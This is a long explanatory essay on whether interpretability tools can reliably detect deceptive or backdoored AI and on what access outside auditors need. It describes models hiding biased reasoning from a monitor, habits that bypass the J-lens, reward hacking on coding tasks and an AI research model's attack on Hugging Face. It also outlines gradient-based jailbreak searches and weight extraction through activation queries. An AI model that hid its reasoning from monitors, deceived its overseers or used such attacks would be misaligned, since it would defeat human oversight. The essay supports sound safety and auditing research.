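Suppose a J-lens and an NLA each wrongly report "fraud" on 5% of honest expense forms. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1 form in 400. If their mistakes have the same cause, both could be wrong on as many as 1 in 20. The value of a second reading therefore depends mostly on how differently the two tools work.

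The J-lens and the NLA are less independent than they seem. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), Neel Nanda expects their readings to be correlated because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, the directions it uses for words. If a direction is close to the one for "fraud" for some unrelated reason, both tools could report that word. Nanda still thinks agreement between the two tools somewhat supports each.

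Agreement between methods is better evidence when one of them doesn't use the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues traced the intermediate results of sums such as (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and found that each mattered in its own band of layers, in the order a person would calculate them. They found the same bands when they replaced the J-lens directions with ones computed from average differences between activations. Nanda considers this strong evidence that the lens didn't produce the bands.

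Two tools can also give different readings of the same activation without either being wrong, because different sets of directions can add up to that activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained two SAEs with 131,000 features each on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. They conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses. An auditor who finds a "fraud" feature in one SAE should therefore train another and check whether a similar feature appears.

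### Changing the activation

Two independent methods may correctly find a concept that the model never uses, so researchers also edit the activation and see whether the model's output changes. The J-lens passed such a test when replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs in the model's answer. If removing the "fraud" direction made the agent stop inventing expenses, an auditor would have good reason to think that the direction had helped cause them.

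But an edit can fail even when the reading is right, because another part of the model may do the same job instead. It can also succeed misleadingly, by activating a route the model would not normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies of both problems, and others that found many incompatible causal explanations for the same behaviour, and even causal explanations of random networks. The danger is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction gives the result they want. The J-lens leaves less room for this, because researchers compute its directions before they look at the test question.

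An edit may also work only by making a particular word more likely, as may have happened when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an NLA explanation. They consider their experiment with odd and even numbers better evidence, because they changed only "reward" to "penalty" and the model gave more odd numbers.

The same study shows why a failed edit can be hard to interpret. Steering often changed the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but replacing the activation with the rebuilt "mouse" version did not. In Haiku 3.5, the replacement worked at the layer where earlier research had located the plan for the rhyme, so the Opus edit may have failed because it was made at the wrong layer.

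Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the J-lens favours "coherent features". Roughly, these are directions in which a small push grows as it passes through the layers and has a consistent effect across contexts. The reading may therefore miss a direction that promotes "fraud" in some contexts and suppresses it in others, even if that direction matters a great deal on this form. When the researchers varied the coherence of features in an artificial task, the response of the lens changed as their theory predicted.

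### The J-lens on Qwen

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated many of the J-lens experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They averaged the lens over 25 passages of 128 tokens each. Nanda reports that the central claims held up, including that the model stores intermediate results in a form the lens can detect.

The clearest successes were in tests on prompts in several languages and on misspelled words. In the multilingual test, the lens found the unstated concept, and the researchers could change the answer by swapping that concept. Other effects, such as the effect of swaps on what the model reported, went in the expected direction but were weaker than in Claude. Scores on a word-association test were poor, but Nanda counts it as a success because the test accepted only one answer per question and related words ranked well. That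 judgement is reasonable, though Nanda made it after seeing the results.

The researchers tried to reproduce two of the Claude results in Qwen, the planning of rhymes and the intermediate steps in sums, and failed at both. Nanda suggests that they may have made a mistake or that Qwen may be less capable than Claude. The failures don't cast much doubt on the results for Claude, but an auditor can't assume that the lens will reveal the same kinds of reasoning in every model.

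The results on questions with an unstated middle step were ambiguous. Swapping that step did change Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the three numbers in an activation measure how French something is, how Chinese it is, and whether the question asks for a capital. Each word's score is its row multiplied by the activation:

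| Word | Row | Score for (1, 0, 1) | Score after swapping France and China, (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| China | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Beijing | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The swap changes the top answer from Paris to Beijing by replacing "French" with "Chinese", which the model combines with "capital". The model never looks anything up, although the result is the same as if it had looked up the capital of China.

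If a real model worked like this, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well at the same layer. In Claude, swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the model, which is evidence of two separate steps. The Qwen results don't show this. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many closely related pairs, such as France and Paris.

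The team also found something that the Claude paper had not. Qwen's readings of ambiguous sentences included single Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" and similar phrases. When the researchers steered the model away from these tokens, it recognised puns less often. It normally pointed out the joke when told that a boiled egg every morning is "hard to beat", but one steered reply praised the egg's nutritional value instead. However, steering at a single position had no effect, and removing the tokens' directions entirely did very little. The stronger steering may have worked by disrupting the model more generally, so Nanda treats the finding as preliminary.

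The replication took little compute. For each passage, building a J-lens takes one backward pass through the model per number in an activation. For a model with activations of 2,880 numbers, 25 passages would take 72,000 passes, compared with 2.88 million for the 1,000 passages in the original paper. The team also used four passages to build a lens for a much larger Qwen model with 397 billion weights. This took about an hour on eight H200 processors, and the lens seemed to do reasonably well, though they didn't check it thoroughly.

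Nanda expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. He also expects many false positives, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

### Facts that somebody planted

These tests are easier to interpret when researchers know the right answer. Li and colleagues taught a model facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and then had Patchscopes and LIT answer questions from its activations. When the facts matched common associations with a person's name, LIT named the correct country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the names and facts were entirely made up, neither method answered any question correctly.

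The researchers then taught a describing model a larger set of made-up facts. It could now answer some of the questions, but it did about as well when it read the activations of a model that had never learned those facts. LIT averaged about 27% when the target had not learned the facts and 24% when it had. Some answers would have been right by chance, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the describing model still seems to have been reporting mostly its own knowledge.

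However, a linear probe trained directly on the activations did no better than LIT, so the facts may have been hard to read from that part of the model by any method. The study used only models with about 8 billion weights and did not test NLAs. Its warning still applies to them, because an NLA starts with the knowledge of the model it copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA could infer things that aren't in the activation it reads.

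Artificial data with a known answer can also distinguish between tools that score equally well on other measures. When Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations in which every direction was equally common, one SAE design recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions. Another recovered only three, although it explained about two-thirds of the variance. The test assumes that real activations are also sums of a few directions, as in the superposition hypothesis. If they are not, an SAE could pass the test and still misdescribe a language model.

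The J-lens passed a test of this kind on the model with a hidden objective, although planted flaws may leave unusually clear traces. Passing such a test is a reason to put some trust in a tool, but its later readings can still be wrong.

### Readings after further training

Developers often keep training a model after researchers have tested a tool on it, and that training can change the tool's readings. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares J-lens readings from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, with readings from a model trained as an assistant. In one example, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain has gone. In the middle of that sentence, the assistant model's readings included "unsafe" and "dangerous", but when the dose was normal they included "safely". The base model's readings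 were words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in nine prompts that mentioned a death. The base model and the trained assistant both responded sympathetically, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the assistant while it was still processing the user's message. Training had apparently put the assistant's own reactions into the J-space. An auditor who learned from the base model that "dangerous" usually refers to something in the text could therefore misread it in the assistant.

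Training might also change how a model represents a concept, so that a lens or probe made before training reads the wrong direction. This could have affected *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which trained models to accept false statements. Part of the training rewarded a model for not citing where it had read these statements, so its answers were no longer good evidence of what it believed. The researchers therefore searched its J-lens readings for words related to falsity and found no sign of disbelief. But they had computed the lens only once, on the original model. It would have been safer to recompute it after training and check that it still detected disbelief in statements the model plainly rejected.

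A J-lens is easy to recompute. Retraining an NLA takes far more work, so auditors will be tempted to reuse an old one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their NLAs seem to work well on related versions of a model, but that they did not study this carefully. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* also raises the general concern that training a model to produce harmless-looking readings could make those readings less reliable.

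A larger change may come from models that reason in vectors, passing lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing words. Current models have to express intermediate results in their vocabulary at every written step, which may be one reason word directions are such a good guide to the middle layers. Nanda worries that enough training to reason in vectors could make a model's representations drift away from directions that correspond to human language. If that happened, a lens would still return a list of words, because its formula always produces one.

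*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies of existing models of this type in which the vectors that looked like reasoning often didn't cause the answer. For these models, even a reading that matched the vector perfectly could be wrong about why the model acted, so an auditor would have to repeat the studies' interventions before relying on the reading.

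## Whether a clean reading shows that nothing is wrong

A tool can miss things even if everything it reports is true. Suppose an auditor reads an agent's middle layers while it fills in a thousand expense forms and never finds "fraud" or any related word. The agent may be honest, or it may cheat in a way the tool can't detect, or only on forms unlike these. A reading with nothing alarming in it is reassuring only if the auditor knows that the tool would detect a problem if there were one.

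Tom McGrath, chief scientist of Goodfire, thinks well of the J-lens but compares it to an X-ray, whereas people want the *Star Trek* device that shows everything. "For auditing, you probably want more of a guarantee," he told MIT Technology Review in July 2026. A clean J-lens reading leaves most of the model unexamined, because the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in Claude's activations.

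### Proving a negative

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, makes the general argument against relying on a clean reading. He was responding to the hope, which he once shared, that looking inside an AI could show for sure whether it was deceptive. A deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but it should find it much harder to fake its own internal computation. Amodei, in the essay that prompted Nanda's, suggested that developers who could look inside models might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically, whereas today they can discover a jailbreak only by trial. To know that they had succeeded, developers would have to show that no jailbreaks were left.

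Nanda objects that this reasoning holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to compare the readings with. A search can turn up evidence of deception, but it can hardly prove that there is none, because the searcher may have missed it. He asks whether someone would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. A small deceptive part could be in the part they don't understand.

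In the discussion below the essay, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get round this by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another reader replied that explanations so far cover perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of models they try to explain. Nanda added that the part researchers think they understand might still contain the deception. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction depends on the exact strength of each feature, and those numbers could carry information that nobody has understood. The proposal is impractical for now, since even the readable substitute that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small model often predicted a different next word from the original.

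Nanda's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He doubts that any current line of research will achieve very high reliability with superintelligence, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expects earlier systems to be easier to evaluate, and he wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defence. He says he can't predict what thousands of AI researchers might achieve. An auditor of a current model can therefore accept his argument and still ask how far a clean reading lowers the chance of a flaw.

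### What silence is worth

Whether a clean reading shows that nothing is wrong depends mainly on how many flawed models the tool would have caught. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 models, 100 have a serious flaw. A screen based on readings catches 90% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

The screen flags 90 flawed models and 495 sound ones, so a flagged model has a 90 in 585 chance of being flawed, or about 15%. It clears 10 flawed models and 9,405 sound ones, so a cleared model has about a 0.1% chance of being flawed. If the screen catches only half of the flawed models, it clears the other 50, and a cleared model's chance of being flawed rises to about 0.5%.

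The same calculation is simpler with odds, the number of flawed models for each sound one. If *d* is the share of flawed models that the screen catches and *f* is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags, a clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 5%, this is about a tenth when *d* is 90% and about a half when *d* is 50%. When *d* is also 5%, it is exactly 1, and the auditor learns no more than they would by flagging one model in twenty at random.

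| Share of flawed models caught | Chance of a flaw after a clean result, starting from 1% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 1% | 20% |

Nobody has 10,000 comparable models to count, so the starting chance is a judgement. An auditor might put it much higher than 1% for a model whose predecessor had attacked real companies. But the multiplier doesn't depend on the starting chance, so auditors can report the multiplier and let people who disagree about the starting chance work out their own answers.

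### Measuring the detection rate

Researchers can estimate *d* by mixing model organisms with similarly trained sound models and giving them to testers who don't know which are which. The testers fix the rules in advance, including the prompts, the positions in the text, the list of alarming words and the number of hits needed to flag a model. The share of flawed models they flag is an estimate of *d*, and the share of sound models they flag is an estimate of *f*.

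Suppose the testers find all 20 flaws. A screen that catches a share *d* of such flaws has a *d*²⁰ chance of catching all 20, which falls to 5% when *d* is about 0.86. The testers can then say with 95% confidence that the screen catches more than about 86% of such flaws. This is the rule of three again, applied to missed flaws instead of failed trials. If the testers miss one of the 20, the bound drops to 78%.

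Establishing a high detection rate takes many models. A lower bound of 99% requires finding 299 planted flaws without a miss, and Nanda's 99.9% would require about 3,000. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues) includes 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, and four models that share a behaviour are not independent trials.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a J-lens signal in both of the two models it tested with planted flaws. That result puts the detection rate above 22%, but only if the two flaws count as a random sample of the flaws that matter and the researchers fixed their word lists in advance. The clean comparison models, one for each flaw, show only that the false-alarm rate is below 78%. The experiments were meant to find out whether the lens can detect a planted flaw at all, and they did that well, but they give very little idea of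 how often it would.

They also show that the detection rate depends on the whole procedure as much as on the lens. In the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the signal was strongest at the "I" that Gurnee and colleagues put at the start of each response, and weaker over the first 20 tokens that the model wrote itself. There was no signal on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who used only general conversation would have cleared the model.

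### Flaws unlike the planted ones

Finding 20 out of 20 is no evidence about flaws of a different kind. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that, for deception, it is hard even to decide which examples belong in the trial. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system acts in order to give somebody a false belief. A poker player's bluff counts because it depends on what an opponent will think, but an opossum playing dead doesn't, because it is following an instinct. A dog that whines at the door, then goes out and plays, is harder to classify. It may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One clue is whether it stops whining when the owner plainly doesn't believe it.

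Researchers can test whether a model is deceiving deliberately by changing what it has reason to believe and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Without that test, they can't rule out that a flaw they planted is only an automatic response. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, for example, has probably learned to respond to the name, without any plan to mislead her. A detector could find 20 models like that and still miss one that plans to deceive.

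Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have learned a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. A detector that doesn't flag the model has missed a case if researchers count this as strategic deception, but is correct if they don't, so the measured detection rate depends on how they classify the model.

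Researchers often get examples of deception by telling a model to play a deceptive character, but it is unclear whether the model then intends to deceive anyone. In J-lens readings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, "disclaimer" and "fictional" frequently ranked high just before the model replied as one of 40 characters, but not when it answered as Claude. A detector trained on role-played lies could therefore learn to recognise the fiction and miss a real lie.

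No workaround fully solves these problems. Researchers can use the chain of thought to label examples, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models but perhaps not for later ones. They can also train a detector on simple deception and hope it works on complex deception. This kind of generalization has often worked in machine learning, but to check it here they would need the complex examples they lack.

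The J-lens may have the opposite weakness of missing habits more easily than plans. Gurnee and colleagues say that practised computations, such as Claude's tracking of line length, can bypass the J-space, and that misbehaviour might too if training has reinforced it often enough. A model rewarded thousands of times for flattering its graders might go on flattering people without "flattery" or anything like it appearing in the readings.

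One of their experiments shows how this could happen, although it involved a good habit. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about honesty and other principles whenever somebody interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. They then tested it in 100 role-plays whose instructions told it to deceive the user, without ever asking it to reflect. Its deception score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.05, down from 0.38 before the training, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in its readings. But when the researchers removed the directions for 63 of these words, the score rose only to 0.23, while the same edit raised the original model's score to 0.48. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the improvement didn't depend on those words. It may have depended on other words, or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.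 In a second test, about whether Claude would admit to a software bug it had faked, removing the directions for 176 such words undid nearly all of the improvement.

Hiding a thought from the lens on purpose may be harder. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about each of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept appeared among the top five words of the reading in nearly every trial, and the word "damn" did so in 82% of them. Claude suppressed concepts somewhat better with other prompts, and nobody had trained it to hide concepts from the lens. Still, a clean J-lens reading is probably better evidence that a model isn't improvising a plan than that it isn't acting out of habit.

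### Several imperfect methods

Nanda wants auditors to use several methods together, with interpretability supplying "de-correlated signal". One black-box method he lists is to put the same questions to many copies of a model, which can't coordinate their answers, and look for inconsistencies. Another is to edit a model's chain of thought so that the model seems to have concluded that it isn't being tested.

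A second method adds less if it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two screens each catch 80 of 100 flawed models and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, 4 of the 100 flawed models pass both. If 1% of all models are flawed, a model that passes one screen has a 0.21% chance of being flawed, and a model that passes both has a chance of about 0.045%.

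Suppose that 15 of the 100 flawed models have a kind of flaw that neither screen can detect. Each screen still catches 80 models, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem. But about 15 flawed models now escape both screens, and a model that passes both still has a 0.17% chance of being flawed, only slightly lower than after one clean result. Even ten screens with the same blind spot would miss those 15 models.

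The J-lens and behavioural tests should partly complement each other. Harmful habits such as flattery tend to show up often, so ordinary tests can measure them even if the habits bypass the J-space. To work out a plan for the occasion and keep it out of its answers, a model needs several steps of reasoning, and the J-space seems to matter most for such tasks. A backdoor could escape both methods, because a test may never include the trigger, and the model's response to it may have become automatic and bypass the J-space.

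Methods can also fail together when they all rely on the same prompts. If a model recognises a test and never considers misbehaving, its actions, written reasoning and internal readings may all look clean, unless the auditor searches for the recognition itself. Similarly, if developers adjust every tool until it finds the same 20 planted flaws, the tools will agree on those 20 but may all miss the next one. Shared misses occurred with the hardest models in *AuditBench*, where neither internal nor black-box tools did much better than plain chat.

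Auditors can run every method on the same planted flaws and count how many escape all of them. If none of 20 escapes, they can be 95% confident that the combination catches more than 86% of such flaws, even if the methods tend to miss the same ones. But the trial may misjudge which method would contribute most on a released model. One reader of Nanda's essay points out that companies take far more care over how a commercial chatbot presents itself than researchers take with a model organism. A released model may therefore be more thoroughly trained to give harmless-sounding answers, and black-box questions might reveal less about it than readings do, even if they expose planted flaws.

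### Screening and safety cases

A screen can be useful even if a clean result proves little. In the example with 10,000 models, auditors who investigated only the 585 flagged models would find 90 of the 100 flawed ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this use for the J-lens, which takes so little compute that developers could run it over large numbers of transcripts and send the suspicious ones for review.

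People may stop checking models once the screen has cleared them. Auditors can guard against this by investigating a random sample of the cleared models with slower methods. This can also reveal misses in real use that planted flaws might not. When misses are rare, though, the sample has to be large. Auditors would need to investigate about 2,400 of the 9,415 cleared models to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10 flawed ones.

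*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly presents lie detectors as an extra layer of safety when a developer deploys a model it doesn't fully trust, but relying on them alone still seems risky. But without lie detectors, a developer that relies on behavioural tests has to trust that its model can't game them.

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine all this evidence, and one way is to write a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that a system is safe. A reading can be one part of that argument. Suppose the claim is that a coding agent will not secretly sabotage a company's software. The developer might support it with tests on past projects, a monitor that reads the chain of thought, a J-lens screen with a measured detection rate, and a rule that a person must approve any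 change to critical code. If a later trial showed that the screen caught half of planted saboteurs instead of 90%, reviewers could work out how much weaker the case had become.

The approval rule doesn't depend on detecting the agent's intentions, so it could still work if the monitor and the screen both missed them. It would fail for other reasons, such as a reviewer approving changes without reading them. Another reader of Nanda's essay says that research on AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they are untrustworthy, mostly relies on limits like this on what an AI can do.

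Readings can also strengthen the evidence from tests, since an agent's good behaviour should count for more if the readings show that it rarely suspected it was being tested. But reviewers should not then treat the clean tests and the clean readings as independent evidence, because both come from the same transcripts and both miss any situation those transcripts didn't cover.

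## Who may look inside, and whether an outsider can check what is found

Reviewers of a safety case also need a way to check the readings in it. Nearly all the published readings of Claude come from Anthropic, which has access to activations that outsiders normally can't obtain. Nanda's team could repeat much of the J-lens work on Qwen because Alibaba publishes that model's weights, but they couldn't check whether "fake" appeared while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario. Anthropic has published many results that embarrass it, which is a reason to give it some trust. But a company that wants to release a model also decides which readings to make and which to publish.

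### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Their best argument is that access to the weights makes it easier to find inputs that cause a model to fail. Suppose an auditor wants to change one token in a 20-token prompt so that the model complies with a request it should refuse. With a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, there are about four million possible changes. A black-box auditor has to guess which ones to try, but an auditor with the weights can compute gradients in one backward pass and combine them with the embedding table to get a rough estimate of the effect of every change. The auditor can then test only the few hundred most promising changes and repeat the search from the best one. Such searches often produce nonsensical prompts that a person would be unlikely to try.

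Giving auditors gradients helps them keep up with attackers, even though attackers don't have the gradients of a closed model either. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people who used an open model's gradients to search for an attack and found that the result also worked on the closed models.

Auditors with white-box access can also alter the activations directly to try to make the model misbehave. This may reveal a backdoor without anyone having to guess its trigger. Withstanding these attacks is more reassuring than withstanding attacks on the inputs alone. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may be no real input that produces the altered activations.

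Fine-tuning tests whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. A few new training examples can bring such an ability back. The result matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or that someone might steal.

Casper and colleagues also think activations can help show that a problem is absent. They imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If a classifier can't tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to suit the user's politics. The argument is sound if the classifier would have found the information had it been there. But a capable model probably does represent what a user has just said about their politics, so this test would often be inconclusive.

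Training records and documents can be at least as useful as activations for finding a cause. Anthropic needed them to investigate Mythos 5's biased reasoning and the unexpected Russian. Casper and colleagues note that outside researchers found child-abuse material in widely used training datasets after earlier checks had missed it. Using the developer's own code also saves auditors time, because fine-tuning a large model can otherwise take weeks of trial and error to set up.

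### Theft, secrecy and cost

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's filters and fine-tune it to undo its safety training. Training methods are trade secrets, and a list of successful attacks would be useful to criminals. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google also argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

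Auditors could work at the developer's offices, on its machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who examine nuclear facilities on site. AI auditors could sign the same confidentiality agreements as employees, and Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks, since competitors regularly recruit them. But an auditor who works for several developers could carry secrets between them.

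Auditors could also work remotely through an interface that runs their tools on the model and returns the results but not the weights. They might develop a tool on a mock model they can fully access, then submit it to run on the real one. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access". This access would be enough for most of the readings described so far, since a lens or a probe needs activations and gradients but no copy of the model.

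Access to activations can reveal a model's weights. In a secret model the size of gpt-oss-120b, the last step would multiply a list of 2,880 numbers by the unembedding matrix to produce 201,088 scores. If the interface returned both the list and the scores, each query would supply 201,088 equations about the unembedding. After 2,880 suitable queries, an auditor could solve for all 579 million of its weights. Those are only about 0.5% of the model's weights, but the same method works on any matrix whose inputs and outputs the interface returns.

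A limit of 2,000 queries would block this calculation but also weaken the audit. By the rule of three, 2,000 clean trials can only show that a failure rate is below about 0.15%. It would be better to allow many queries and restrict what each one returns, for example to the top 25 words from a lens or one score from a probe. Even probe scores need a limit, because an auditor who could choose 2,880 different probes could work out the whole activation from their scores. Casper and colleagues consider the design of such interfaces an open problem and want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

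Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass them, even unintentionally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often decline to promise that they won't train on evaluators' data. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that protects each side's information from the other, but by January 2026 they had used it only on small systems that weren't in production.

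### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and more than forty co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much readers should rely on an audit. At higher levels, the auditors see more for themselves and take less on the company's word. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Access to the models | What could still escape the auditors | Rough cost |
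|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with chains of thought and token probabilities | Undisclosed models, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, plus samples of training logs and data | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
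| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model, plus training data | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | White-box, plus tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if enough investment began soon. Auditors get full access to activations only at AAL-3, although at AAL-2 they may use some internal information to investigate whether a model is deliberately doing badly on tests.

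The levels describe how far an audit depends on trusting the company, but they show little about how well the auditors' tools work. A team at AAL-3 could confirm that a developer had run its J-lens screen exactly as described, on the same model that it sells, and still not know what share of flawed models the screen would miss. An audit that relies on readings therefore needs both a high assurance level and a measured detection rate.

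Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A company may run many versions of a model, including research models that have more freedom than its public products. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a research model of this kind. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the attack happened well before outsiders usually test a model, so testing the finished version could not have caught it.

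An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes a system prompt, a filter or the model itself. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when any of them changes. Findings from a J-lens screen should lapse after further training until someone has retested the screen's detection rate.

Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can. This would remove some of the advantage of hiding bad results, but it only works if the auditor can afford to lose the company as a client. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm stood to lose both if it displeased Enron. Brundage and colleagues want auditing kept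 strictly separate from consulting, and auditors paid in ways that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

### What outside evaluators have seen

Until early 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documents about how a developer had trained a model. In the deepest arrangements with the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, Brundage and colleagues knew of access to chains of thought, model versions without some of the usual safeguards, a few private documents and one staff interview. The US and UK governments' testing institutes also had early access to some models. Evaluators often had only days or weeks to test a model, and the developer sometimes changed it during testing.

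Access then improved quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. METR states that the companies had not removed anything that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, it saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). An ordinary reader can't check those passages, but METR tries to mark where private evidence affected its conclusions.

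All of this access depended on the developers' permission. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing before release. Brundage called the decision a "worrying precedent". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex as saying that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

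In the same month, however, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" by mid-October and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Some Anthropic employees read Claude's activations as part of their job, so employee-like access could include activations, and METR's reports should show whether it does.

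In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company testing four claims, including that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers and that any reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. OpenAI will give them selected models, training checkpoints and training data, and the computing power they need for their own tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, have six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

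Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task is to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings and will use them to debug training runs, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks it looks much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). That seems right, and Brundage and colleagues want auditing kept separate from consulting, which would rule out treating this work as an audit. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it can't do much to reassure somebody who doesn't already trust OpenAI.

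Apollo's terms are better suited to informing the public. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its two reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain these limits as essential to the agreement. Readers may therefore learn that evidence is missing.

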